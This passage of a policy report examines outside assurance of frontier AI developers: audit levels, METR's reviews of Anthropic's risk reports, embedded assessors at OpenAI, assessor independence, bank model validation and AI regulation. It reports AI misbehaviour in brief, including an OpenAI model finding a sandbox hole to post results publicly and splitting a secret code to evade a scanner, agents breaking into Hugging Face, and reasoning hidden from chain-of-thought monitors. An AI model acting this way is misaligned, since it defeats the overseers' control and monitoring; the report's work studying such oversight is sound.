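| AAL-3 | Examination of all relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | The same, with more confidence | Some important deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | As for AAL-3, with methods that would expose a dishonest company | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for | Not yet feasible |

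AAL-4 is demanding because a company that lies carefully can show an auditor the same documents as an honest one. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the company cannot fake, such as proof that none of its computers is training an undisclosed model. Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and developers to fund research into ways to produce such evidence.

How long an audit's results should count as current depends on how fast its subject changes. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of anything that can change overnight, such as a model's settings.

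Deeper access also gives outsiders more of a company's secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the audit team should see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Another option is for an AI model to summarise the material, though the auditor would then have to trust that model. Companies have some reason to worry about leaks. METR, the non-profit evaluation group, had two security incidents in 2026, and in one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

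Three of the paper's authors work at METR, two at Apollo Research and one at Transluce. All three organisations assess AI developers, so they stand to gain work if the proposal succeeds.

Outsiders have gained much more access since January. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that examined the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR could test internal models and read their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Each company received a private report and decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control.

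Outsiders have also attacked the systems that developers use to monitor their own agents. A METR employee spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks doing it at OpenAI. Both projects found new vulnerabilities. This work comes close to AAL-2 in access but is much narrower in scope, because AAL-2 calls for a view of the company's risks as a whole.

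### METR's five reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. It agreed with Anthropic's overall rating every time, but its reservations became more serious.

| Published | Subject | What METR saw | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The unredacted report, internal documents, sample test data and written and spoken answers from staff | The rating was right, but some of the reasoning might be overconfident |
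| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other materials | Risk was very low but not negligible, and several supporting claims were weak |
| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February report | The report and some non-public materials | Risk was very low, but the report had not shown it |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited |
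| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, in the August report | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR first sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", which asked the company to confirm the assumptions that METR's judgment would depend on. It then followed up on points such as how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR was unable to publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

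METR also examined the passages that Anthropic planned to remove from the public version. It asked how much Anthropic was removing, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the balance between secrecy and the public interest was fair, and whether any of the removed material was relevant to a disagreement between METR and Anthropic. The redactions were small and marked in the text, and METR considered them reasonable.

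Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about whether Opus 4 could reason in misaligned ways without writing that reasoning down. Anthropic argued that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that simple misaligned reasoning might be "instinctual" and never appear in the written chain of thought, so anyone monitoring that text would miss it. METR still thought this unlikely in such a limited model.

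METR's comments led to changes, and the issues listed in its review fell from 6 significant and 17 minor in an earlier draft to 3 and 9 in the final version. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also added a summary of some of the redacted evidence to the public report. But because both sides revised their documents, a reader of the final versions cannot tell how good the report was before METR saw it. METR may also partly be reviewing its own work, since its suggestions shaped the report.

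METR had a better procedure by March 2026. Anthropic revised its report on Opus 4.6 during the review, so METR (2026) published one review of the original and another of the revision, and recommended that readers use the first. METR objected mainly to Anthropic's alignment assessment. It knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It also admitted that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This record of public use is fair evidence about the model, but it isn't available to anyone deciding whether to release it.

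The May review was harsher. Anthropic had based part of its case on a survey about internal use of its model. METR found that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* keeps the verdict that the report does not adequately support its conclusion.

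Outside review can also help before the reviewer has read anything. In August 2026, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic staff came across the batch that their own search had missed, which documented the fourth break-in by a Claude model.

### The light review of October 2026

Jurkovic and colleagues wrote METR's October review from a single document, Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication but did neither, and METR changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

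In its review, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk from misalignment as low in July. But METR attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

In short, METR agrees that risk is low, but its agreement rests mainly on a kind of inability argument, which weakens as models become more capable. The rating should therefore come with the condition that it lapses when Anthropic has a substantially more capable model.

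METR also had little confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some invented figures show what follows from that. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is higher than "low". Anthropic's methods give a rating of "low" 95 per cent of the time when that is correct, and 60 per cent of the time when the risk is really higher. After seeing a rating of "low", the outsider should put the chance of a higher risk at

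(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 6.6 per cent

so the report has removed only about a third of the worry. If the methods missed a higher risk just 10 per cent of the time, the chance would fall to 1.2 per cent.

Anthropic withheld some examples from the public report, and METR wrote in its review that these examples led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In 2025, METR had judged the redactions reasonable, but this time they made the developer look better. The public learned this only because an outside reviewer had read the fuller version.

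Anthropic's August report also includes a review by its own model, Claude, of the misalignment argument. This may help the company find mistakes, but a review by a developer's own model is not independent.

The veto is a problem even though Anthropic did not use it. Suppose a developer commissions ten reviews and blocks two of the three harsh ones. The public then sees eight reviews, only one of which is harsh. An assessor should at least be free to announce that the developer has blocked a review.

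### What Anthropic redacted in November

METR had far more access for its next project, a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. If AI does most of the work of building better AI, capabilities could grow faster than the safeguards against them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, along with the fifth review in the table.

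Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It was also free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

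Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since every competitor would be interested in evidence that a technique makes research much faster. The problem will recur, because the strongest evidence about this kind of risk will often be valuable to competitors too. METR found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

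METR had seen much more evidence in November than in October, but it could no longer publish all of its reasoning, and readers had to take much of it on trust. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain, so another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion.

The companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows what the extra access made possible. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Such a threshold is meant to prompt action before the risk becomes high, so a model can cross it while the risk is still low. But the finding came 16 weeks after 15 July, which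 is slow for an early warning.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Embedded assessors work inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to its staff and internal systems. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, argues for this approach. Most third-party evaluators have tested models from outside the developer, shortly before release, but much of the risk depends on how the developer uses and controls its models internally. On-site access is also easier to keep secure than sensitive files copied and sent elsewhere.

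GovAI recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for escalating serious concerns. The assessors should cover at least three subjects: how the developer monitors its own AI agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned.

That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators such as METR. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

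METR's November assessment shows how outside review has worked at Anthropic so far. METR had wide access, Anthropic had broad rights to redact, and METR had the right to disclose redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to their October review before Anthropic announced its new arrangements for evaluators, and METR expects different terms in future.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two have described their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. The team will look at whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally,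 and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

Transluce has a narrower task. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models after training, to see how well the tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce will report to both OpenAI and the public.

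OpenAI's protocols cover four matters that affect how far readers can trust the results:

- Access: the assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, and the two sides agree the scope. Apollo Research describes its own access as "scoped", so it cannot look at whatever it likes.
- Publication: the assessors can publish after a responsible disclosure period, which gives OpenAI time to respond first. Apollo Research may also explain publicly what conditions and limits it worked under.
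- Conflicts of interest: the assessors disclose their conflicts, and there are cooling-off periods, which usually means a wait before someone moves between an assessor and the company it assessed.
- Disputes: the protocols set out how the two sides resolve disagreements. A procedure of this kind is much stronger if somebody outside the company has the last word.

The delay before publication needs a limit. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports seven principles, in one of which OpenAI had already asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security hole, which criminals could exploit before it is fixed. But if Transluce finds that a test of deception is badly designed, early publication is unlikely to help a criminal, and customers who rely on that test need to know. A fixed deadline, with extensions only for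 exploitable flaws, would allow time for security fixes and keep customers informed.

Critics say that OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of "employee level" access. In his blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it does not meet the pledge, but welcomes it because OpenAI chose credible assessors without being forced to. The pilots also fall short of GovAI's recommendations because they last six weeks or four months rather than being continuous. They could still be a reasonable first step if OpenAI extends them and widens the access.

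### Are the assessors independent enough?

METR attracts the most criticism because it does so much of the outside checking. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could take away.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges replies that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. METR deserves credit for the disclosure, and its reviews contain criticism that Anthropic probably did not welcome, but disclosing a conflict does not remove it. METR could also keep staff with close friends at Anthropic off its Anthropic reviews and state in each review that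 it had done so.

METR has agreed with Anthropic's ratings in all five of its verdicts, but this does not show whether METR is independent. It could have agreed because the models really were low-risk or because it was reluctant to say otherwise. METR's reservations are better evidence of its independence, since a reviewer under Anthropic's influence would have had little reason to tell the public that a report was inadequate.

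Gyges is most convincing about assessors' lack of authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. METR could then announce that it had lost access, which would embarrass the company. A right to disclose limits, like the one Apollo Research has, makes such announcements easier. The risk of embarrassment gives a developer a reason to behave well, but the assessor still has no power to stop a dangerous project.

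Outside reviewers have too few staff, which limits what even a willing company can learn from them. Suppose a team of six people, the size of Apollo Research's, each read 100 records per working day for four months. Together they would read about 51,000 of the 481 million records in which Anthropic found its four break-ins. If they chose records at random, their chance of finding any of the four would be about 1 in 2,400. A small team can do much more by testing the company's search, for example by planting fake incidents in the records and counting how many the search finds. The three-week attacks on monitoring systems take the same approach.

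An assessor paid by the company it assesses faces a problem familiar from accounting, where an auditor who upsets a client may lose the next contract. METR seems less exposed to this than a commercial firm. It accepts donations, and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. However, METR states that AI companies have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it needs for its evaluations and research. A developer could therefore put pressure on METR without paying it.

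Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders should concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. She thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague and nobody has settled methods for measuring the risk. Publishing the evidence would let other scientists form their own view and find out which evaluators are good. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, but the views in the paper are her own.

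An assessor's social ties matter much less if outsiders can check the evidence. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and METR did not publish everything about the Hugging Face case either. But the November assessment, published six weeks after her essay, shows how far a developer's redactions can limit her approach. When most of the best evidence is secret, readers have to rely on the assessor's reputation, so social ties matter again.

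### Comparing the remedies

Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to make outside assessors more trustworthy. The table compares three of them with professional training, which would address the shortage of qualified people.

| Remedy | How it would work | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | A recognised programme certifies auditors at several levels and in specialties, and holds them to account | An accredited auditor still depends on the company for access |
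| An overseer of auditors | A non-profit body, with standards that the government approves, checks auditors' work and can revoke their accreditation | The overseer needs scarce experts of its own |
| Payment that the developer does not control | Someone else chooses and pays the auditor, perhaps from a fund to which all developers contribute | The developer can still refuse access or redact findings |
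| Professional training | Accountants learn how to test models, and machine-learning researchers learn how to judge evidence and give an opinion | Developers may hire the people it produces |

The overseer is patterned on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from the industry. They would use standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor.

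An overseer looks like the most useful remedy for the problem METR met in November. It could read the unredacted assessment and confirm that Anthropic had removed trade secrets rather than bad news, without revealing anything to competitors. Accreditation would not have helped, since few people doubt METR's competence, and neither would a change in who pays. An overseer could not make a developer grant access to auditors unless the law gave them a right to it.

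Ordinary products such as the invented hospital model have different needs. The software company could choose among many small testing firms, and a hospital would struggle to tell a good one from a bad one. Accreditation would help, and so would independent payment, because a firm that depends on fees from software companies has a reason to be lenient. The hospital could arrange independent payment now by choosing and paying the assessor itself. The purchase contract could require the company to give the assessor its test records and prevent the company from vetoing the report.

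## How organisations decide with the reports

An assurance report has no effect until someone with authority acts on it. That person usually has not run any of the tests and may have only an hour to read the results. Banks have dealt with this problem longer than AI developers have, because they have used statistical models for decades to price loans, catch fraud and estimate losses.

### How banks divide the work

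Suppose one team at a bank builds and tests a model that predicts which mortgage applicants will fail to repay. Validators, who did not build it, then examine its design and data and compare its predictions with what borrowers actually did. Internal auditors check whether the validators are rigorous and whether staff follow the bank's policies, generally without repeating the validators' work.

The bank also keeps an inventory of the models it uses or is developing, which helps managers find weaknesses that several models share. If twelve models depend on the same forecast of house prices, a bad forecast could make all twelve wrong at once, even though each passed its own validation.

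Validation takes time, so banks sort their models into tiers by importance. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), three American banking agencies base importance, which they call materiality, on a model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much the bank's business decisions depend on the model's output. The mortgage model would be in the top tier and get a full validation. If a model only forecasts how many customers will visit a branch, the bank might just list it and check occasionally that nobody has started using it for something more important.

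At many banks, the validators' report on an important model goes to a committee, which has four options.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Invented hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The model meets every criterion, and the residual risk is within the tolerance | Use the model on all general wards |
| Approve with conditions | Someone can repair the faults, and the risk is acceptable in the meantime | Use it for three months while the company adjusts it to the new blood analyser |
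| Restrict | The evidence supports some uses but not others | Use it only for patients aged 50 or over |
| Refuse | No condition or restriction would make the risk acceptable | Rely on the nurses' ordinary rounds |

Committees can easily set conditions for approving a model and then forget them. Each condition needs an owner, a deadline and a consequence if the owner misses it, because without these the committee has in effect approved the model unconditionally.

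The validators also need enough influence to stop a bad model. The agencies call this "effective challenge" and expect challengers to have expertise, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get changes made. A junior validator who finds a serious flaw in a senior executive's favourite model may lack that standing.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

American banks built these arrangements largely around SR 11-7, a letter on model risk that the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011. On 17 April 2026, SR 26-2 replaced both that letter and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. SR 26-2 keeps effective challenge, validation and the inventory, but gives banks more freedom. The law firm Davis Polk describes the new approach as "more principles-based".

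| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of review | At least once a year for each model | Depends on the model's purpose, method and changes |
| Who validates | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | Rigour matters more than organisational structure, though challengers still need enough independence |
| The board | Ensures that model risk stays within its tolerance | No specific tasks |
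| Which banks | All those that the Federal Reserve supervises | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |

The agencies also promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The promise spares banks some paperwork, but it makes it harder for a validator to delay a launch. Under the old letter, the validator could warn that the bank's supervisor expected a proper validation first, whereas an executive can now reply that the supervisor has no fixed expectation.

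The new guidance excludes generative AI and agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", but its principles apply to other AI models. It would cover the mortgage model even if that model used machine learning, but not a chatbot that answers customers' questions. A bank has to rely on its own risk management for anything outside the guidance. The agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones, according to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026).

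This boundary may be hard to maintain. Suppose an AI agent reads applicants' payslips and passes their incomes to the mortgage model. The guidance does not cover the agent, but validators have to assess the quality of a model's inputs, so they would have to test how often the agent misreads a payslip.

The Federal Reserve and its partners also accept that a bank may sometimes have to use a model before validation is finished, for example to meet an urgent business need. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricting its use. A sensible bank would also set an end date for using the model unvalidated, since a team that can already use its model has little reason to press for validation to be finished.

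### Who approves at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a similar process for the company's risk reports. Internal experts write the report, and other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, read the report and this feedback, then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the company's separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve the report only if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

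The directors ordinarily learn of a decision after the chief executive has made it. A bank would have a similar arrangement if its head of lending approved the lending models and told the board later. The internal feedback helps by showing the directors what the company's own experts doubted. Anthropic also gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees and lets staff report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

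The timing of the reports also limits their influence. Anthropic does not publish one with each new model, so it makes many decisions between reports. If it finds that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next risk report must examine whether the decision to use the model still looks reasonable. This review may improve later decisions, but staff may have been using the model for months by then.

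OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. In November 2026, OpenAI said it now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, also commits the company to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. A board could check each of these validity conditions at its next meeting. OpenAI defines the harms fairly precisely, and they include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But it gives no figure for how likely such an incident must be to make the risk unacceptable,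 so a director cannot tell how close a model is to the limit.

### The four responsibilities in the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, divides risk work into four responsibilities. The last two columns of the table give rough equivalents.

| Responsibility | What it involves | In a bank | In the invented hospital |
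|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the organisation handles risk | The board | The hospital's board |
| Ownership | Managing a risk and answering for it | The head of mortgage lending | The medical director |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and watching how they manage the risk | Validators and risk managers | Staff who track alarms and incidents |
| Assurance | Checking for the board that the arrangements work | Internal auditors | The outside assessor |

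The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study from October, analyses what this part of the code means in law and how it reflects good practice in other safety-critical industries. It concentrates on the division of responsibilities, which it finds most in need of clarification, and gives developers a detailed checklist. The code also requires developers to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Whether the scheme works could depend on these resources, because risk owners need computing time to run the tests that show how large a risk is.

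The code's assurance providers can work inside the company, so they are not necessarily independent. If the same executive owns a risk and oversees its management, nobody more senior will challenge how that executive handles it.

For EU purposes, OpenAI gives oversight to the board of its Irish subsidiary. OpenAI's framework does not name the holders of the other three responsibilities, though it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework. An assessor should ask whether the Irish directors see the evidence before the company's leadership approves a release, and whether they could stop that release in Europe.

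### What the board needs on one page

The board needs to know which decision it is being asked to make and how much risk it has agreed to tolerate. A technical annex can give the detection rate for every ward without including either. The board also needs a list of changes since the last report, because few directors could spot them by comparing two documents of nearly 200 pages. Disagreements and unmet conditions should be included too. Summaries tend to leave them out as a report moves up an organisation, because each summary is shorter than the last and its author wants a clear message.

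In this fictional example, the hospital's board has left approval of the deterioration model to the safety committee, which sends the board this record.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to use version 3.1 on adult general wards from 1 May to 31 July |
| Expected harm | About 15 patients seriously harmed in three months with the model, and about 31 without it |
| Tolerance | 45 patients a year, or about 11 in three months. Approval needs an explicit exception |
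| Main findings | The model catches 82 per cent of deteriorating patients (criterion: 80), but only 70 per cent since the hospital changed its blood analyser. There are 1.1 false alarms for each true one (limit: 4) |
| Changes since January | The committee set its criteria and its tolerance before it knew about the analyser |
| Dissent | The night nursing manager opposes approval because false alarms could delay care for other patients, and the estimate of harm leaves this out |
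| Conditions | Before launch, the IT department makes unanswered alerts go to a second nurse. By 17 July, the company adjusts the model to the new analyser and the assessor retests it |
| If a condition is not met | No launch without the second-nurse alert. If the company misses its deadline, the hospital withholds payment and the committee meets within a week |
| Owner of the risk | The medical director, who signs to accept about 15 cases |
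| Outcome | Approved with conditions, by seven votes to one. Approval ends on 31 July unless the committee renews it |

The estimate of 15 uses the lower detection rate, since the hospital will keep the new analyser. It also assumes that nurses notice half of the patients the model misses, and the case for approval depends heavily on that assumption. If they noticed none, about 30 patients would come to serious harm in three months, almost as many as the 31 expected without the model. If they noticed a third, about the lowest share consistent with the test, the figure would be about 20. The night manager's objection is harder to answer, because nobody has estimated the harm from false alarms. The committee could ask her to count, during the first month, how often an alarm takes a nurse away from another patient.

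Under the record, the model is not switched off automatically if the supplier misses its deadline. On these figures, switching it off would roughly double the number of patients harmed because of the supplier's delay. Withholding payment puts the pressure on the supplier instead.

### Did a report or an incident prompt OpenAI's pauses?

Few organisations publish enough about their decisions for outsiders to tell whether a report changed one. OpenAI has described three pauses in 2026, which makes it one of the better sources of evidence.

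| Pause | What OpenAI stopped | What happened beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed on 20 July | Staff use of a model that works alone for long periods | The model evaded restrictions while staff were using it |
| Disclosed on 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Its agents broke into another company's systems, and early evidence suggested that its Astra model had dangerous hacking skills |
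| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |

In the case disclosed in July, tests before deployment had missed that an OpenAI model would bypass restrictions, so a report based on them would have supported approval. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then followed a benchmark's instructions to post the results on a public website. In another task, it split up a secret access code so that a scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI noticed the behaviour because it had given only a few staff access and was monitoring their use. It built new tests from the failures, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access.

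The August pause is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: the break-in at Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

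The dates suggest that the incident came first. OpenAI stopped some research immediately after the break-in, and determined only on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level. If the two-week training pause was over when the company announced it on 18 August, it must have begun by 4 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also places the pause after the incident. However, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but conceded that the incident had underscored the urgency.

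The assessment of Astra still affected what OpenAI did. The company delayed the model's release, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August. It also began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, rather than just training and evaluations, required its strictest security for work on the model, and kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August. Fortune reports that the Preparedness Framework had already committed OpenAI to pausing development when a model reached the Critical level, so the company was less able to dispute what the finding meant.

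On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release and gave some of its evidence. For example, in tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, an earlier model tried to break into surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI did not say how many tests it ran, so readers cannot work out how high Astra's true rate might be. It promised fuller results in the system card at launch, so outsiders learned of the decision before they could examine the case for it.

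Less than three weeks later, OpenAI had to stop again. Its August measures had included stronger barriers between risky work and the internet, and it had restarted the large training run once its new requirements were in place. The second failure is a reason to doubt that the checks before the restart were thorough enough, although the model that got online in September may have belonged to different work.

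Each of the three pauses followed an incident, but this does not show that reports are useless. The public is more likely to hear about a pause than about a model that a team quietly fixed because it expected reviewers to reject it. The Astra case suggests that an assessment has more influence when a company decides in advance how it will respond to a bad result.

At Anthropic, a bad rating usually has no fixed consequence. In February 2026, the company withdrew its earlier commitment to pause, as Axios points out. It still promises to delay development, but only if it has or will soon have a model that meets its threshold for automated research and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believed it had a significant lead. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider"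 a pause.

### When approval becomes routine

A committee may approve sixty models in a row because developers repair or withdraw faulty ones before the meeting, or because it doesn't read the reports carefully enough to find faults. If one submission in ten had a serious fault, the chance of sixty without any would be about 0.2 per cent. The inventory should record models that teams repaired or withdrew after validation, so that the board can tell which explanation is more likely.

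Sometimes the cause is a lack of time. A committee that meets for two hours a month and considers 40 models a year has 36 minutes for each. If the chief validator decides on the 30 least important models instead, the committee has almost two and a half hours for each of the other ten. That is a good reason to have tiers, provided that someone occasionally checks whether teams are understating a model's importance to avoid the committee.

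Members also rely on each other to find flaws. If six members read a report independently and each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a flaw, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will. If five of them leave the reading to the chair, the chance falls to 30 per cent. Members could each write down a provisional decision and their main doubt before the discussion. The organisation could also occasionally give the committee a report with a planted error, such as test patients who also appear in the training data, and tell the members afterwards whether anyone found it. Some members would resent this, but it would be a far more direct test of how well they read than meeting minutes.

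Finally, an organisation can decide in advance what happens if nobody reaches a decision. In most committees, a project continues unless somebody objects strongly enough to stop it. OpenAI has reversed this for its most serious monitoring alerts. Its safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, so the people who want to continue have to produce the evidence. This rule suits a training run because a needless pause wastes mainly money and time. In the invented hospital, a needless pause could harm patients, so the committee should instead meet within a day of a serious warning about the model, while its alerts stay on and nurses make extra rounds.

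## What regulators require and what they do with it

A hospital committee or a developer's board decides only for its own organisation. Regulators can demand the evidence behind the decision, and some can overrule it. The table compares the main regimes in the European Union and the United States. A provider is a company that puts an AI system or model on the market under its own name.

| Regime | Who reports | On what | To whom and when | What is public | What the authority may do |
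|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | Technical documentation, monitoring after sale, serious incidents | National authorities: documents on request, most incidents within 15 days | A database entry for many systems | Test the system, order repairs, withdrawal or recall, and fine |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers | How they built the model and what it can do | The EU's AI Office, on request | A summary of the training content | Evaluate the model, order changes, restrict or recall it, and fine |
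| EU AI Act, the most capable models | Providers | Also a safety framework, a model report and serious incidents | The AI Office: the report normally by release, incidents within 2 to 15 days | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce risk | The same |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | A safety framework, a report on each new model, risks from internal use, critical incidents | The state's emergency office: internal risks every three months by default, incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The framework and the model reports, with redactions | Seek up to $1 million per violation in court |
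| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, much as in California | Much as in California | A new state office: incidents within 72 hours | Much as in California | Seek up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| US medical devices | Manufacturers, and hospitals for some incidents | Safety and effectiveness, then deaths, injuries and malfunctions | The FDA: before sale, then most incidents within 30 days | A summary of the decision, and most incident reports | Refuse the product, set conditions, inspect, and order a recall |

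All six regimes rely on what a company writes about its own product, which is documentation rather than assurance. They differ in who checks that documentation. The FDA reviews the evidence before the company can sell a device that needs authorisation. In California, nobody has to check a developer's report, although the attorney general can sue over a false one.

### EU rules for high-risk systems

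The EU AI Act has two main groups of high-risk systems. The first covers sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. The second covers AI in products that already need outside safety checks under EU law, including many medical devices. The invented hospital model would probably belong to the second group if the hospital were in the EU.

Before selling such a system, the provider must write technical documentation covering the nine items in Annex IV of the Act. The items include the system's version and intended purpose, design, training data, test results, known limits, risk management, later changes and a plan for monitoring. Responsible staff must date and sign the test reports. Annex IV does not require an outside assessor's conclusion, a level of confidence or an expiry date.

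An authority can demand this file, but a customer usually cannot. In the invented example, the company refused to show the assessor its training records. An EU authority could require a description of the data and, in some circumstances, access to the data itself. The hospital would receive only the instructions for use, which must give the model's accuracy and known limits. The authority might never ask for the file, which is the most informative document, and the hospital committee that needed it would have to negotiate access in the purchase contract.

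Most providers in the first group check their own compliance, though biometric systems may need an outside check. Many products in the second group also need an outside check, in which a certification body examines the AI together with the rest of the product.

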